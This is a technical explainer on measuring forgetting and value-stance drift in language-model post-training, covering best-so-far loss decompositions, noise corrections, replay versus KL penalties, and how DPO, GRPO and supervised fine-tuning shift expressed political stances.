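A model's average score can rise even as it gets worse at many of the questions. OpenR1-7B, an openly available reasoning model, correctly answers 56.6 percent of the questions in OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. The model it was developed from answers 42.5 percent. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, compared the two models question by question and found that 9.2 percent of the questions had gone from right to wrong. The 14-point rise therefore combines a gain of about 23 points with a loss of about 9.

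An iterative run produces many checkpoints, and performance on a prompt can improve, get worse and improve again between them. Comparing only the first and last checkpoints misses these changes.

### Attained gain and unrecovered loss

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* compares each prompt with its own best result so far. Let $m(q,t)$ be the probability that checkpoint $t$ solves prompt $q$ in one attempt, and let $m^\star(q,t)$ be the highest such probability at any checkpoint up to $t$. Adding and subtracting this best value gives

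$$m(q,t)-m(q,0)=\big[m^\star(q,t)-m(q,0)\big]-\big[m^\star(q,t)-m(q,t)\big]$$

Averaged over prompts, the first bracket is the attained gain, or how far the model rose above its starting point at its best. The second is the unrecovered loss, or how far it is now below its best. Neither can be negative, and

$$\text{net change}=\text{attained gain}-\text{unrecovered loss}$$

The table works this out for three prompts over four checkpoints. The last three columns are for the whole run.

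| Prompt | Start | Check 1 | Check 2 | Check 3 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Q | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| R | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.77 |

Over the three checks, the attained gain rises from 0.13 to 0.27 to 0.30, and the unrecovered loss rises from 0.03 to 0.17 to 0.20. The difference between them is 0.10 at each check, so the average is flat from check 1 onwards, and a team looking only at the average might conclude that training has stopped having any effect.

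Total variation adds up the size of every change between consecutive checkpoints, in either direction:

$$V(q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big|m(q,t)-m(q,t-1)\big|$$

P and Q each have a total variation of 0.6, equal to the distance between their first and last values, because each moved in only one direction. R has a total variation of 1.1 but ended only 0.3 above its start, so it reversed direction. A steady loss therefore appears as a large unrecovered loss with no excess variation, while oscillation appears as variation well above the net change. The distinction matters when a team decides where to stop, because R's unrecovered loss was 0.4 at check 2 but zero at check 3, and a team that stopped at check 2 would have shipped the worse version.

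### How noise imitates forgetting

A team can only estimate $m(q,t)$ from the share of correct answers among a limited number of samples. Because these estimates are noisy, the highest of several is usually an overestimate.

Suppose a model solves a prompt exactly half the time at each of ten checkpoints, and the team draws 16 responses per checkpoint. Each estimate has a standard error of 12.5 points. On average, the highest of the ten estimates will be about 69 percent and the latest will be 50 percent. The team will therefore measure an average unrecovered loss of about 19 points, even though the model hasn't changed. The attained gain will also be about 19 points too high, so the two errors cancel and neither is visible in the net change.

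The false loss also grows over the run, from about 7 points after two checkpoints to 14 after five and 19 after ten, which looks like steady forgetting. Evaluating more often increases the false loss. Drawing 160 responses per checkpoint instead of 16 reduces it to about 6 points. Noise alone also produces a total variation of about 1.3 in this example, even though true values above one can only come from reversals.

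*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* corrects the best-so-far estimate by splitting the samples for each prompt and checkpoint into two random halves:

1. Use the first half to choose the checkpoint with the highest score so far.
2. Score that checkpoint on the second half.
3. Swap the halves, repeat, and average the two scores.

In the example, the second half's score averages 50 percent and the estimated loss averages zero, because the luck that made the checkpoint stand out was in the first half. The researchers split 160 responses 100 different ways and averaged the results. They kept negative estimates, since rounding them up to zero would bring back some of the upward bias. Any remaining bias in the corrected estimate is downward, because noise sometimes leads to choosing a checkpoint that was not really the best. A clearly positive corrected loss is therefore good evidence that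 the model got worse.

A separate test checks whether the success rate on a single prompt has changed between two checkpoints. It takes the total number of correct answers at both and calculates how unevenly chance would divide them if the rate had stayed the same. At the 5 percent level used in the paper, 16 samples per checkpoint are enough to detect only large changes. If 16 answers are correct in total, a fall from 11 to 5 is within the range expected by chance, while a fall from 12 to 4 counts as a decline. With 160 samples per checkpoint, a fall from 90 to 70 is enough. The test still allows a false decline in up to 2.5 percent of comparisons, so over ten intervals as many as a quarter of unchanged prompts could show at least one.

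#### Single answers and lucky guesses

Li and colleagues used a simpler version of the same measure. They generated one answer per question from each of eight checkpoints, using greedy decoding, and counted the questions that an earlier checkpoint answered correctly but the last one did not. Across several Qwen2.5 models and benchmarks, this loss ranged from 6.4 to 56.1 percent of the questions.

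The top of that range is poor evidence of forgetting. It comes from a model that ended at 25.3 percent on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, which is about what random guessing would score. The model had answered 81.4 percent of the questions correctly at least once across its eight checkpoints, but guessing afresh at each checkpoint would have done so for 90 percent. The losses of 15 to 19 points on OlympiadBench are more believable because its answers are much harder to guess, though some of them probably come from problems that the model could solve only some of the time throughout training.

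Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, correct for guessing. They compare a model before and after a stage of training and count each question that goes from right to wrong as forgetting and each that goes from wrong to right as a gain. They then assume that the model either knows an answer or picks at random among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all answers, because each one comes with $k-1$ wrong guesses on average. The share of questions that luck alone would turn from right to wrong is

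$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

and they subtract this from the raw count. On a four-option test where accuracy falls from 80 to 70 percent, lucky guesses make up 6.7 percent of the earlier answers, and the formula expects 30 percent of these to be wrong later. That is 2 points, so a raw loss of 10 points becomes 8. (The paper gives about 6 for this example, which doesn't match its own formula.)

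Across ten benchmarks, instruction tuning of Qwen2.5-7B produced a corrected gain of 11.0 points and a corrected loss of 8.2, which an overall average would have shown as a small improvement. In maths, the model gained 19.0 points and lost 4.2. On questions about sports and film recommendations, which the researchers group under "culture", it gained 5.2 and lost 16.5.

The correction assumes that guesses before and after training are independent. Two versions of the same model will often make the same guess, so the correction probably subtracts too much. It also doesn't account for questions that the model solves only sometimes. If the success rate is 50 percent both before and after training, a quarter of single-sample comparisons will go from right to wrong. Harmon and colleagues recommend averaging over several random seeds, which makes the total more precise but doesn't remove this excess.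 Estimating a success rate for each question from many samples avoids the problem but takes more compute.

### When a model's own training data cause forgetting

Endogenous forgetting happens even when the set of prompts stays the same, because the policy's own changes alter which prompts and responses it learns from. People usually associate forgetting with a model moving from one task to another.

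This can happen in GRPO because a prompt contributes nothing to the update once all its sampled answers are correct. *MCPO* (2026) reports a run in which the share of such prompts grew to about a quarter. These prompts no longer contribute to training, but updates from other prompts still change the weights the model uses to solve them. The responses also change, because the policy stops producing solutions that have become rare and so stops reinforcing them.

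*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* isolates this effect with supervised fine-tuning. The researchers ran GRPO on logic puzzles, maths and programming, and saved every response with an above-average reward. They then trained fresh copies of the starting model on the saved responses, either in the order GRPO had produced them or in shuffled order, keeping everything else the same. The table gives the unrecovered loss in percentage points and pass@1 in percent.

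| Task and model | Loss, original order | Loss, shuffled | Pass@1, original order | Pass@1, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Qwen2.5-3B | 9.5 | 7.2 | 51.0 | 47.9 |
| Maths, Qwen2.5-3B | 7.9 | 3.6 | 23.2 | 26.0 |
| Maths, Llama 3.2 3B | 7.3 | 4.4 | 21.5 | 22.2 |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-3B | 4.7 | 2.9 | 66.1 | 64.8 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 12.4 | 4.3 | 53.2 | 57.0 |
| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 7.3 | 2.8 | 61.7 | 62.8 |

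Training in the original order caused both a higher attained gain and more forgetting in all six cases. The models learned more at their best but kept less of it, and in four cases they ended with a lower pass@1. For the Llama model on programming, both versions fitted the newest batch about equally well, but the version trained in the original order gradually got worse at predicting the responses from earlier batches.

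The experiment also tests whether the lack of training signal from mastered prompts fully explains the forgetting. GRPO ignores prompts that the model solves every time. When the researchers repeated the experiment with correct responses to those prompts included, the original order still caused more forgetting in every case. Changes in the responses themselves, or in how often each prompt contributes, must therefore also matter.

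#### Replaying successful responses

Shuffling is impossible in a live run because the later responses don't exist yet. Replay is the practical substitute. The researchers stored correct responses as GRPO found them and added a term to the objective that keeps them probable:

$$J(\theta)=J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(q,y)\sim\text{buffer}}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid q)\right]$$

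Here $|y|$ is the length of the stored response in tokens, and $\lambda$ was 0.1. The sampling favours prompts with a low success rate at the last check, since those are the easiest to lose. After the model replays a prompt, that prompt's priority drops to zero and takes an epoch to recover, so the same few prompts don't dominate.

The next table gives results for four of the eight settings, in percentage points.

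| Task and model | Method | Starting pass@1 | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Final pass@1 | Final pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 23.7 | 28.2 | 17.5 | 34.4 | 68.8 |
| | With replay | 23.7 | 22.1 | 4.5 | 41.3 | 75.5 |
| Maths, Llama 3.2 3B | GRPO | 12.3 | 15.1 | 7.7 | 19.7 | 42.7 |
| | With replay | 12.3 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 19.9 | 57.8 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | GRPO | 23.8 | 45.8 | 9.1 | 60.5 | 69.8 |
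| | With replay | 23.8 | 42.4 | 6.6 | 59.6 | 77.9 |
| Letter puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | GRPO | 0.4 | 31.5 | 0.2 | 31.8 | 31.8 |
| | With replay | 0.4 | 59.9 | 1.7 | 58.6 | 59.4 |

Replay left Qwen3-8B-Base 6.9 points ahead on final pass@1, which on its own would suggest that the model learned more. In fact, replay lowered the attained gain by 6.1 points, but it also lowered the unrecovered loss by 13.0. The Llama model on maths is a more extreme case. Its final pass@1 scores with and without replay are within 0.2 points of each other, even though replay preserves 15 points of pass@64. The model started with a pass@64 of 60.2, so replay mostly protected what it could already do.

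Replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of the eight settings and raised pass@64 in all of them. Only the Llama model on programming ended with a lower pass@1.

These experiments used checkable answers rather than preferences, and models of at most 8 billion parameters. Replay carries an extra risk in preference training because a response that won a comparison in round one may be mediocre by round four, or may have won only by exploiting the ranker, whereas a correct answer to a maths problem stays correct. Replaying a flawed response would preserve the flaw. Dong and colleagues' recipe keeps the pairs from earlier rounds, which is similar to replay, but they did not measure whether this reduces forgetting.

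#### When forgetting removes the learning signal

In the letter puzzles, the model must work out which digit each letter stands for in an addition. Ordinary GRPO stopped improving within about 150 steps. The model stopped sampling correct answers to puzzles it had solved only rarely, and a group with no correct answer gave it nothing to learn from. The share of training puzzles that produced any update fell to almost zero. The final model scored 31.8 percent on both pass@1 and pass@64, so it solved roughly a third of the test puzzles nearly every time and the rest almost never.

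Yet this run has the lowest unrecovered loss in the table. The starting model solved 22.4 percent of the puzzles at least once in 64 attempts, but its average success rate was 0.4 percent. If a puzzle drops from one success in 64 attempts to none, its unrecovered loss is only 1.6 points, although the model may never solve it again. A team therefore needs to track pass@k, or best-of-k quality in preference training, alongside the unrecovered loss.

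In preference training, the updates would continue because a ranker can choose even between two bad answers, but the policy could still lose its rare good answers.

#### Replay compared with a KL penalty

A KL penalty is the more familiar protection against forgetting, but it keeps the policy close to a fixed model, so it protects only what that model could do. If the success rate on a prompt starts at 10 percent, reaches 90 and then falls to 40, a penalty for distance from the starting model does nothing to restore the 90 percent and may pull the rate back towards 10.

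The results mostly fit this reasoning. On maths, *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* found that penalties of 0.001 and 0.01 both limited the attained gain and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. On programming, where the starting model could already solve most problems given 64 attempts, the stronger penalty preserved that coverage, but the model learned much less.

The gap was clearest at the high learning rates of $3\times10^{-6}$ and $6\times10^{-6}$, where ordinary GRPO on maths collapsed. A KL penalty did not reliably prevent the collapse, while the runs with replay remained stable and kept improving. The researchers tested only two penalty strengths in the main comparison and kept the reference fixed, so the result provides little evidence about penalties with a moving reference.

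#### Going back to old prompts

*Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReMind, a method that returns to mastered prompts without storing responses. ReMind keeps a queue of prompts for which every sampled answer was correct. Every fifth step, it replaces up to a tenth of the batch with prompts from the queue and samples new answers to them. If all the new answers to a prompt are correct, the prompt leaves the queue. Otherwise, it goes back to the end. About 2 percent of the training prompts come from the queue.

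With an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model, this raised the average score on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.25 to 64.06. The best of three methods that replay stored responses reached 62.02, but the comparison did not include the replay method described above. In preference training, fresh answers also avoid repeating an old ranker's mistakes, because the current ranker ranks them.

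Qin and colleagues also offer two observations as evidence that forgetting is widespread, but both are weaker evidence than they appear. First, validation accuracy under GRPO levelled off after about 100 steps while the number of questions once solved but now answered wrongly kept climbing. Noise alone would make that number climb, because it is measured against the best result so far. Second, 269 of 1,275 reviews of mastered prompts (21 percent) contained at least one wrong answer. Most of their experiments sampled eight answers per prompt, and with eight samples, a prompt with a constant success rate of 97 percent would produce at least one wrong answer in 22 percent of reviews.

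Their experiment on timing is more convincing. Starting from one checkpoint, they reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below the level with immediate review. Both groups contained the same prompts with the same amount of noise, so luck in choosing prompts can't explain the difference.

### Applying the method to preferences

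The decomposition works for any per-prompt score that stays comparable between checkpoints. In preference training, the closest counterpart to a success rate is the policy's win rate on each prompt against one fixed baseline answer, always scored by the same judge. This win rate has to be estimated from repeated samples, so the best-so-far correction is necessary.

Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to measure the margin on a human-labelled pair, or how strongly the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one. Margins can be computed directly from the policy's probabilities, without sampling noise. But a policy may lose margin on pairs of responses it would never write, so a loss on fixed pairs is less serious than a loss in win rate.

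In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used margins to study what happens to one set of preferences when a model trains on another. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on one objective and then trained the resulting model on a second, in both orders for each of four pairs of objectives. They trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights attached to a frozen model. Each stage used its own starting point as the reference during training, but they scored every checkpoint against the original model, so the results are comparable across stages.

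The table shows results for the first objective in both stages. The margin is the average gap in implicit reward, and accuracy is reward accuracy, which starts at 50 percent by construction. The last column is the share of pairs on which the policy's own per-token preference for the chosen response grew during the second stage.

| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin on first objective | Accuracy on first objective (%) | Pairs that improved (%) |
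|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 0.93 → 0.71 | 67.0 → 61.4 | 47.5 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.73 → 0.23 | 66.1 → 55.4 | 39.3 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 4.05 → 3.78 | 86.1 → 80.1 | 60.9 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 0.93 → 0.72 | 66.0 → 57.0 | 43.1 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 14.07 → 16.93 | 95.6 → 95.9 | 71.8 |
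| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 0.62 → 1.23 | 67.3 → 57.4 | 51.3 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 8.20 → 15.11 | 85.1 → 87.8 | 80.8 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 5.33 → 13.11 | 82.4 → 84.1 | 78.3 |

The biggest relative loss was in helpfulness on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labelled dialogue data. Accuracy rose by 16.1 points in the first stage and fell by 10.7 in the second, for a net gain of 5.4. The true attained gain and unrecovered loss must be at least as large as this rise and fall, respectively, because pairs that moved in opposite directions within a stage partly cancel out in the average.

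On UltraFeedback, by contrast, the second stage improved performance on the first objective. The two objectives overlap heavily: training on instruction-following alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3 percent, so the second stage largely continued the same training. Forgetting in sequential preference training therefore depends on which preferences come next. For iterative training, this suggests that new rounds with a consistent ranker put old preferences at less risk than switching rankers or labelling guidelines, although the experiment used fixed pairs and tested neither case.

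In the PKU-SafeRLHF results, the average margin on helpfulness doubled after training on harmlessness, while accuracy fell by 9.9 points. Large increases on some pairs must have outweighed the losses on others, so a team that tracked only the average margin would have reported an improvement.

#### Which pairs change most

Bhandari and colleagues also sorted the pairs into quarters by their margin after the first stage, this time measured by the policy's own log-probability per token, without comparing it to the original model. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the margin fell by an average of 0.093 nats per token in the quarter with the largest margins and didn't change in the quarter with the smallest. When instruction-following followed honesty on UltraFeedback, the margin rose by 1.027 in the quarter with the largest margins and by 0.019 in the quarter with the smallest.

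The strongest preferences are thus not necessarily the safest. But the pattern may come partly from how the pairs were sorted. If the second stage multiplied every margin by the same factor, pairs with large margins would still change the most. Sorting the pairs by their margins in the original model would help check this.

#### Whether the objectives oppose each other

The researchers tested whether the losses occur because the second objective pushes the weights in the opposite direction from the first. They measured the cosine between the two objectives' gradients during the second stage, where −1 would mean the gradients were directly opposed and +1 that they were aligned. The averages ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, so the gradients were almost at right angles in all eight runs, whether the first objective suffered or improved.

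This makes strong conflict unlikely, but weaker conflict is still possible. The adapters have about 84 million trainable weights, and gradients from small batches are noisy, which pulls the measured cosine towards zero. Even slight opposition could add up over hundreds of steps. The measurements also cover only the adapters, at five to eight points in each run and with one random seed.

Evidence on whether preference training erodes other abilities is also mixed. *CapTrack* (2026) compared DPO with instruction fine-tuning under matched conditions and found that DPO caused substantially less loss of general abilities. In the chemistry experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues, however, training with SimPO, an offline preference loss, caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. DPO's reference policy, which SimPO lacks, may explain some of the difference, but *CapTrack* cautions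 that the effects of the method are hard to separate from those of the data.

Bhandari and colleagues suggest several indirect causes for the losses on HH-RLHF, including the absence of the first objective's data from the second stage. Mixing some first-stage pairs into the second stage would test that explanation. If the losses then shrank and progress on the new objective did not slow, a team could treat them as a result of missing data rather than a conflict between the two sets of preferences.

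## Measuring changes in the values a model expresses

Margins on fixed pairs can show that a policy has lost an old preference only if the responses in a pair differ in what that preference concerns. Few pairs differ in the values they express. Bhatia and colleagues estimated the stances of the chosen and rejected responses in two standard preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. In most pairs the stances were nearly identical, and the responses differed mainly in length, tone or style.

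### Why the other curves can stay level

Suppose training makes every supportive answer about immigration more probable by 2 nats. If both responses in a pair are supportive, both gain 2 nats and the margin between them stays the same. The margin changes only in pairs with opposing stances, and even there the effects on accuracy can cancel out. In a set of 1,000 pairs, 40 might differ in stance, with raters choosing the supportive response in 20 and the opposing one in the other 20. A policy that goes from always favouring opposition to always favouring support gets the first 20 right instead of the other 20, so its preference accuracy doesn't change.

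Capability benchmarks, which did not detect the drift in Bhatia and colleagues' models, can also fail to detect much larger changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, fine-tuned eleven copies of Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures of survey answers ranging from all Republican to all Democratic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies' agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, averaged 61.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points across the mixtures. Fine-tuning lowered scores by about 5 points compared with the original model, but the drop did not depend systematically on which opinions the data contained.

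Human preference data also do not fully determine the values a model learns. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever, the model built on Gemma rated variants of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama rated variants of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found the same kind of split across ten leading reward models and traced it to the pretrained base models. A policy trained for several rounds with such a reward model could drift towards the values of the reward model's base model, and accuracy on the human preference pairs might not show it.

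### Turning answers into stances

To see such changes, a team has to ask the model contested questions and classify its answers. Bhatia and colleagues built a test set of 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. The questions come from prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for an earlier dataset. The researchers kept only questions that call for a value judgement, which would exclude "What is the current immigration rate?"

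At each checkpoint, they did the following:

1. They sampled five answers to every question at a temperature of 0.7, with at most 256 tokens each.
2. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. The researchers converted its log-probabilities for the three options into a probability for each stance.
3. They averaged these probabilities over the five answers and then over the questions in the topic.

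The result for topic $T$ at checkpoint $t$ is a set of three numbers, $v_t(T)_s$, one for each stance $s$. Drift magnitude is the change in one of them over a training phase that starts at $t$ and ends at $t'$:

$$M_s(t,t')=v_{t'}(T)_s-v_t(T)_s$$

The three changes add up to zero, because a stance can only gain probability that another loses.

Drift time measures how early the change comes, as the fraction of the phase's training steps that pass before the stance probability gets within the 95 percent confidence interval of its most extreme value. A drift time of 0.09 means the stance probability was close to its highest or lowest value after 9 percent of the steps. If a stance hardly moves, its most extreme value is mostly noise and the drift time means little. In one PPO run, for example, support for immigration had a drift magnitude of 0.00 and a drift time of 0.34.

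#### Changes that cancel out

Drift magnitude uses only the first and last checkpoints of a phase. If support for a topic goes from 0.30 to 0.55, 0.70, 0.45 and then 0.31, the drift magnitude is 0.01, even though at one point most of the model's answers took a side that it had seldom taken before. That matters in iterative training, because the checkpoint at 0.70 may have written the responses for the next round. A useful complement is the largest deviation along the path:

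$$D_s(t,t')=\max_{t\le\tau\le t'}\big|v_\tau(T)_s-v_t(T)_s\big|$$

Here it is 0.40, and comparing it with the drift magnitude shows that almost all of the movement reversed.

The largest deviation has the same upward bias as the best-so-far score in the previous section. With 250 answers per topic, the sampling error at one checkpoint can be about 0.03. The largest deviation over ten later checkpoints could then average about 0.08 even if the stance never changed. Splitting the answers into halves corrects this bias too, but five answers per question are rather few to split, so a team would need to sample more.

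### Which kinds of training move stances

Supervised fine-tuning moved stances quickly, in a direction that depended on the data. When Bhatia and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chat logs, neutral answers on immigration rose by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. The same model trained on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, became only 0.01 more neutral but 0.15 more supportive. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets. Of the examples related to the test topics, 72 percent in WildChat were neutral and 67 percent in Alpaca were supportive.

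The next stage, preference training on UltraFeedback, generally changed the model's stances less. Bhatia and colleagues describe the drift as minimal to none. That description fits abortion, where no stance moved by more than 0.13, but it understates the drift on climate change action, where support rose by 0.20 with PPO and by 0.27 with SimPO.

To find out whether the algorithms or the data were keeping the model's stances from changing, they built 9,453 pairs of responses, one supporting a position and the other opposing it. In one version of the dataset, the supportive response was always chosen, and in the other it was always rejected. The table shows how much the probability of the chosen stance changed in the Llama model first trained on WildChat.

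| Topic | Chosen stance | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | Support | 0.00 | +0.53 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.46 | +0.02 |
| Abortion | Support | −0.01 | +0.84 | +0.43 |
| Abortion | Oppose | +0.01 | +0.90 | 0.00 |
| Climate change action | Support | +0.05 | +0.44 | +0.24 |
| Climate change action | Oppose | +0.04 | +0.57 | +0.02 |

Preference training can clearly change the values a model expresses when the preference pairs contrast those values. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that DPO amplifies stances the model already holds and only partly shifts it towards other stances. Their immigration results fit this conclusion, but on abortion and climate change DPO moved the model further towards opposition than towards support.

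They attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow more drift. They attribute SimPO's small changes to its target margin, since the training signal fades once the chosen response is far enough ahead of the rejected one. But the learning rate for DPO was 20 times the rate for the other two algorithms. The comparison therefore shows what happens at commonly recommended settings, but it doesn't show how much of the difference comes from the loss functions.

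PPO was also much less stable when the Llama model had first trained on Alpaca. Training on the opposing pairs then raised opposition to immigration by 0.37 with PPO, compared with 0.26 with DPO. This is possibly because PPO learns only from the policy's own samples. A model that mostly gives neutral answers rarely produces an opinion for PPO to reinforce, whereas the Alpaca model took sides more often. The result needs checking because the paper lists exactly the same drift magnitudes for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so one of the two sets is presumably wrong.

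Some evidence suggests that supervised fine-tuning also has more influence than later training in production models. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. The resulting models behaved much like the released ones on tests of alignment dilemmas, refusals and cheating at programming tasks. The team does not claim that this holds for other model families. The tests also measured safety behaviour rather than opinions, and they compared only the final models, so stances could have shifted and then returned during the later stages of training.

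### How training amplifies an imbalance

Real preference data will rarely contrast values as consistently as the synthetic pairs do. A modest imbalance, such as 60 percent of the relevant examples leaning one way, is a more realistic worry. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of such imbalances using Pew survey questions that the majorities of two groups of Americans answered differently. They compared Democrats with Republicans, college graduates with people who had a high-school education or less, and evangelical Protestants with everyone else.

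For each comparison they made eleven training sets, in which the share of answers from the first group rose from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. They trained three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters along five paths: supervised fine-tuning alone, or followed by DPO, by GRPO, or by both in either order. Only the last stage used the imbalanced data, and any earlier stages used an even split. The agreement score is

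$$A=\frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model's top answer matches the majority answer of the first and second group. Amplification is how much further the score lies from 0.5 than the mixture does. If 60 percent of the training answers are Democratic and the agreement score is 0.72, amplification is 12 points. The table gives the averages for Llama-3.1-8B on party.

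| Training path | Questions covered in training (points) | Other questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | +13.8 | −4.7 |
| Supervised, DPO | +17.9 | −2.0 |
| Supervised, GRPO | +11.4 | −5.5 |
| Supervised, DPO, GRPO | +0.2 | −10.5 |
| Supervised, GRPO, DPO | +17.3 | −4.1 |

On questions the training data covered in different words, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, comparison and path. On other questions, the models still moved towards the more common opinions, but usually by less than the imbalance in the data.

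Part of the amplification comes from counting only the top answer. A model that had learned a 60/40 split perfectly would rank the 60 percent answer first on every question and get an agreement score of 1. When Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities instead, amplification shrank on all five paths, most for supervised fine-tuning, but did not disappear. Sampling several answers to each question, as Bhatia and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

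Models can also pass on opinions through training data that contain none. Liu and colleagues trained smaller models on answers to maths, knowledge and common-sense questions from pairs of teacher models with opposite leanings. The teachers' agreement scores were 63 points apart on average, and the students' scores were 1.5 to 5.6 points apart in the same direction after training. The effect is small, but a team can't assume another model's responses are neutral just because the prompts are.

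### Reversing a learned preference

To test whether further training on balanced data can reverse a model's drift, Liu and colleagues gave models a political leaning and then trained them again on each of the eleven mixtures. The table shows which share of Democratic answers in the second stage left Llama-3.1-8B roughly neutral, with an agreement score between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Second stage | Republican start | Neutral start | Democratic start |
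|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 70% | 50% | Between 30% and 40% |
| GRPO | None | 50% | 0% to 20% |

A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed the leaning from every starting point, including the intermediate ones, in all three models. DPO on balanced data left most of it in place.

The loss functions explain this difference. For one question, let $\Delta$ be the log-odds that the model gives the Democratic answer rather than the Republican one, and let $p$ be the share of training examples that favour the Democratic answer. If training reaches the minimum of each loss, then

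$$\Delta_{\text{supervised}}=\log\frac{p}{1-p}\qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{DPO}}=\Delta_{\text{ref}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With balanced data, $p$ is 0.5 and the logarithm is zero. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model to even odds wherever it started, while DPO leaves it at the odds of its reference policy. In these experiments the reference was the model at the start of the DPO stage, which already had its leaning. At $\beta=0.1$, which Liu and colleagues used, a model that favours the Republican answer by about 4,800 to 1 reaches even odds only when 70 percent of the data favours the Democratic answer.

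The same formula shows why DPO amplifies majority preferences. If the model starts at even odds, a 60 percent majority multiplies the odds of the majority answer by 58, so the model ends up giving that answer 98 percent of the time.

Liu and colleagues used a learning rate 40 times lower for DPO and GRPO than for supervised fine-tuning, so smaller updates may explain some of the persistence. Smaller updates can't explain all of it for DPO, because under this formula balanced data would preserve the leaning no matter how long training continued.

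GRPO failed in a different way. The model that started out Republican stayed Republican even when the reward always favoured the Democratic answer and no KL penalty discouraged it from changing. The likely cause is that all eight sampled answers to a question were usually the same, which leaves GRPO without a learning signal. Paths with both DPO and GRPO were often worse. When GRPO came last, no mixture produced equal agreement from 4 of 11 starting points for Llama, 5 for Qwen and 8 for OLMo. When DPO came last, the numbers were 3, 7 and 0, so the effect of the order varies between models.

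#### Waiting for a drift to pass

These results are a reason not to expect a change in values to fade by itself. If a team trains with DPO and replaces the reference every round, a stance learned in round one becomes part of the reference for round two. Balanced pairs then do not move the model back towards its original stance. Repeated imbalance is worse, since at $\beta=0.1$ each round with a 60 percent majority could multiply the odds of the majority stance by another factor of 58.

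A fixed reference should help, because $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ then stays at the original model's log-odds and balanced pairs pull the policy back towards them. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and it would require pairs that contrast the two stances, which standard preference datasets mostly lack. If the team wants to restore the old stance, returning to an earlier checkpoint or briefly running supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers is probably more reliable than more rounds of the same training.

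A drift may persist even after it seems to have reversed. Liu and colleagues took models that had all ended up leaning Democratic and tried to push them towards Republican answers. The table gives the share of Democratic answers that flipped in models with two training stages.

| First leaning | Prompt demanding the Republican answer | Halving the last stage's change to the weights | Fine-tuning on 40 Republican answers |
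|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 14% | 1% | 26% |
| Neutral | 39% | 13% | 29% |
| Republican | 2% | 59% | 37% |

The models that started out Republican were least affected by the prompt, but their new leaning depended heavily on the last update. Undoing half of a reversal should bring much of the old leaning back, so the fine-tuning result is more informative, because its 40 examples came from other questions. In models with three training stages, the gap was much wider, at 83 percent for a Republican start and 28 percent for a Democratic one. A stance score that has returned to its old level therefore needs a follow-up test, similar to the relearning tests used for lost abilities.

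### Whether a drift is a fault

Drift magnitude does not show whether a change is good or bad. One of the 11 topics in the test set is racism, and a model that becomes 0.1 more opposed to racism gets the same score as one that becomes 0.1 more opposed to immigration. Most developers would welcome the first change and want an explanation for the second.

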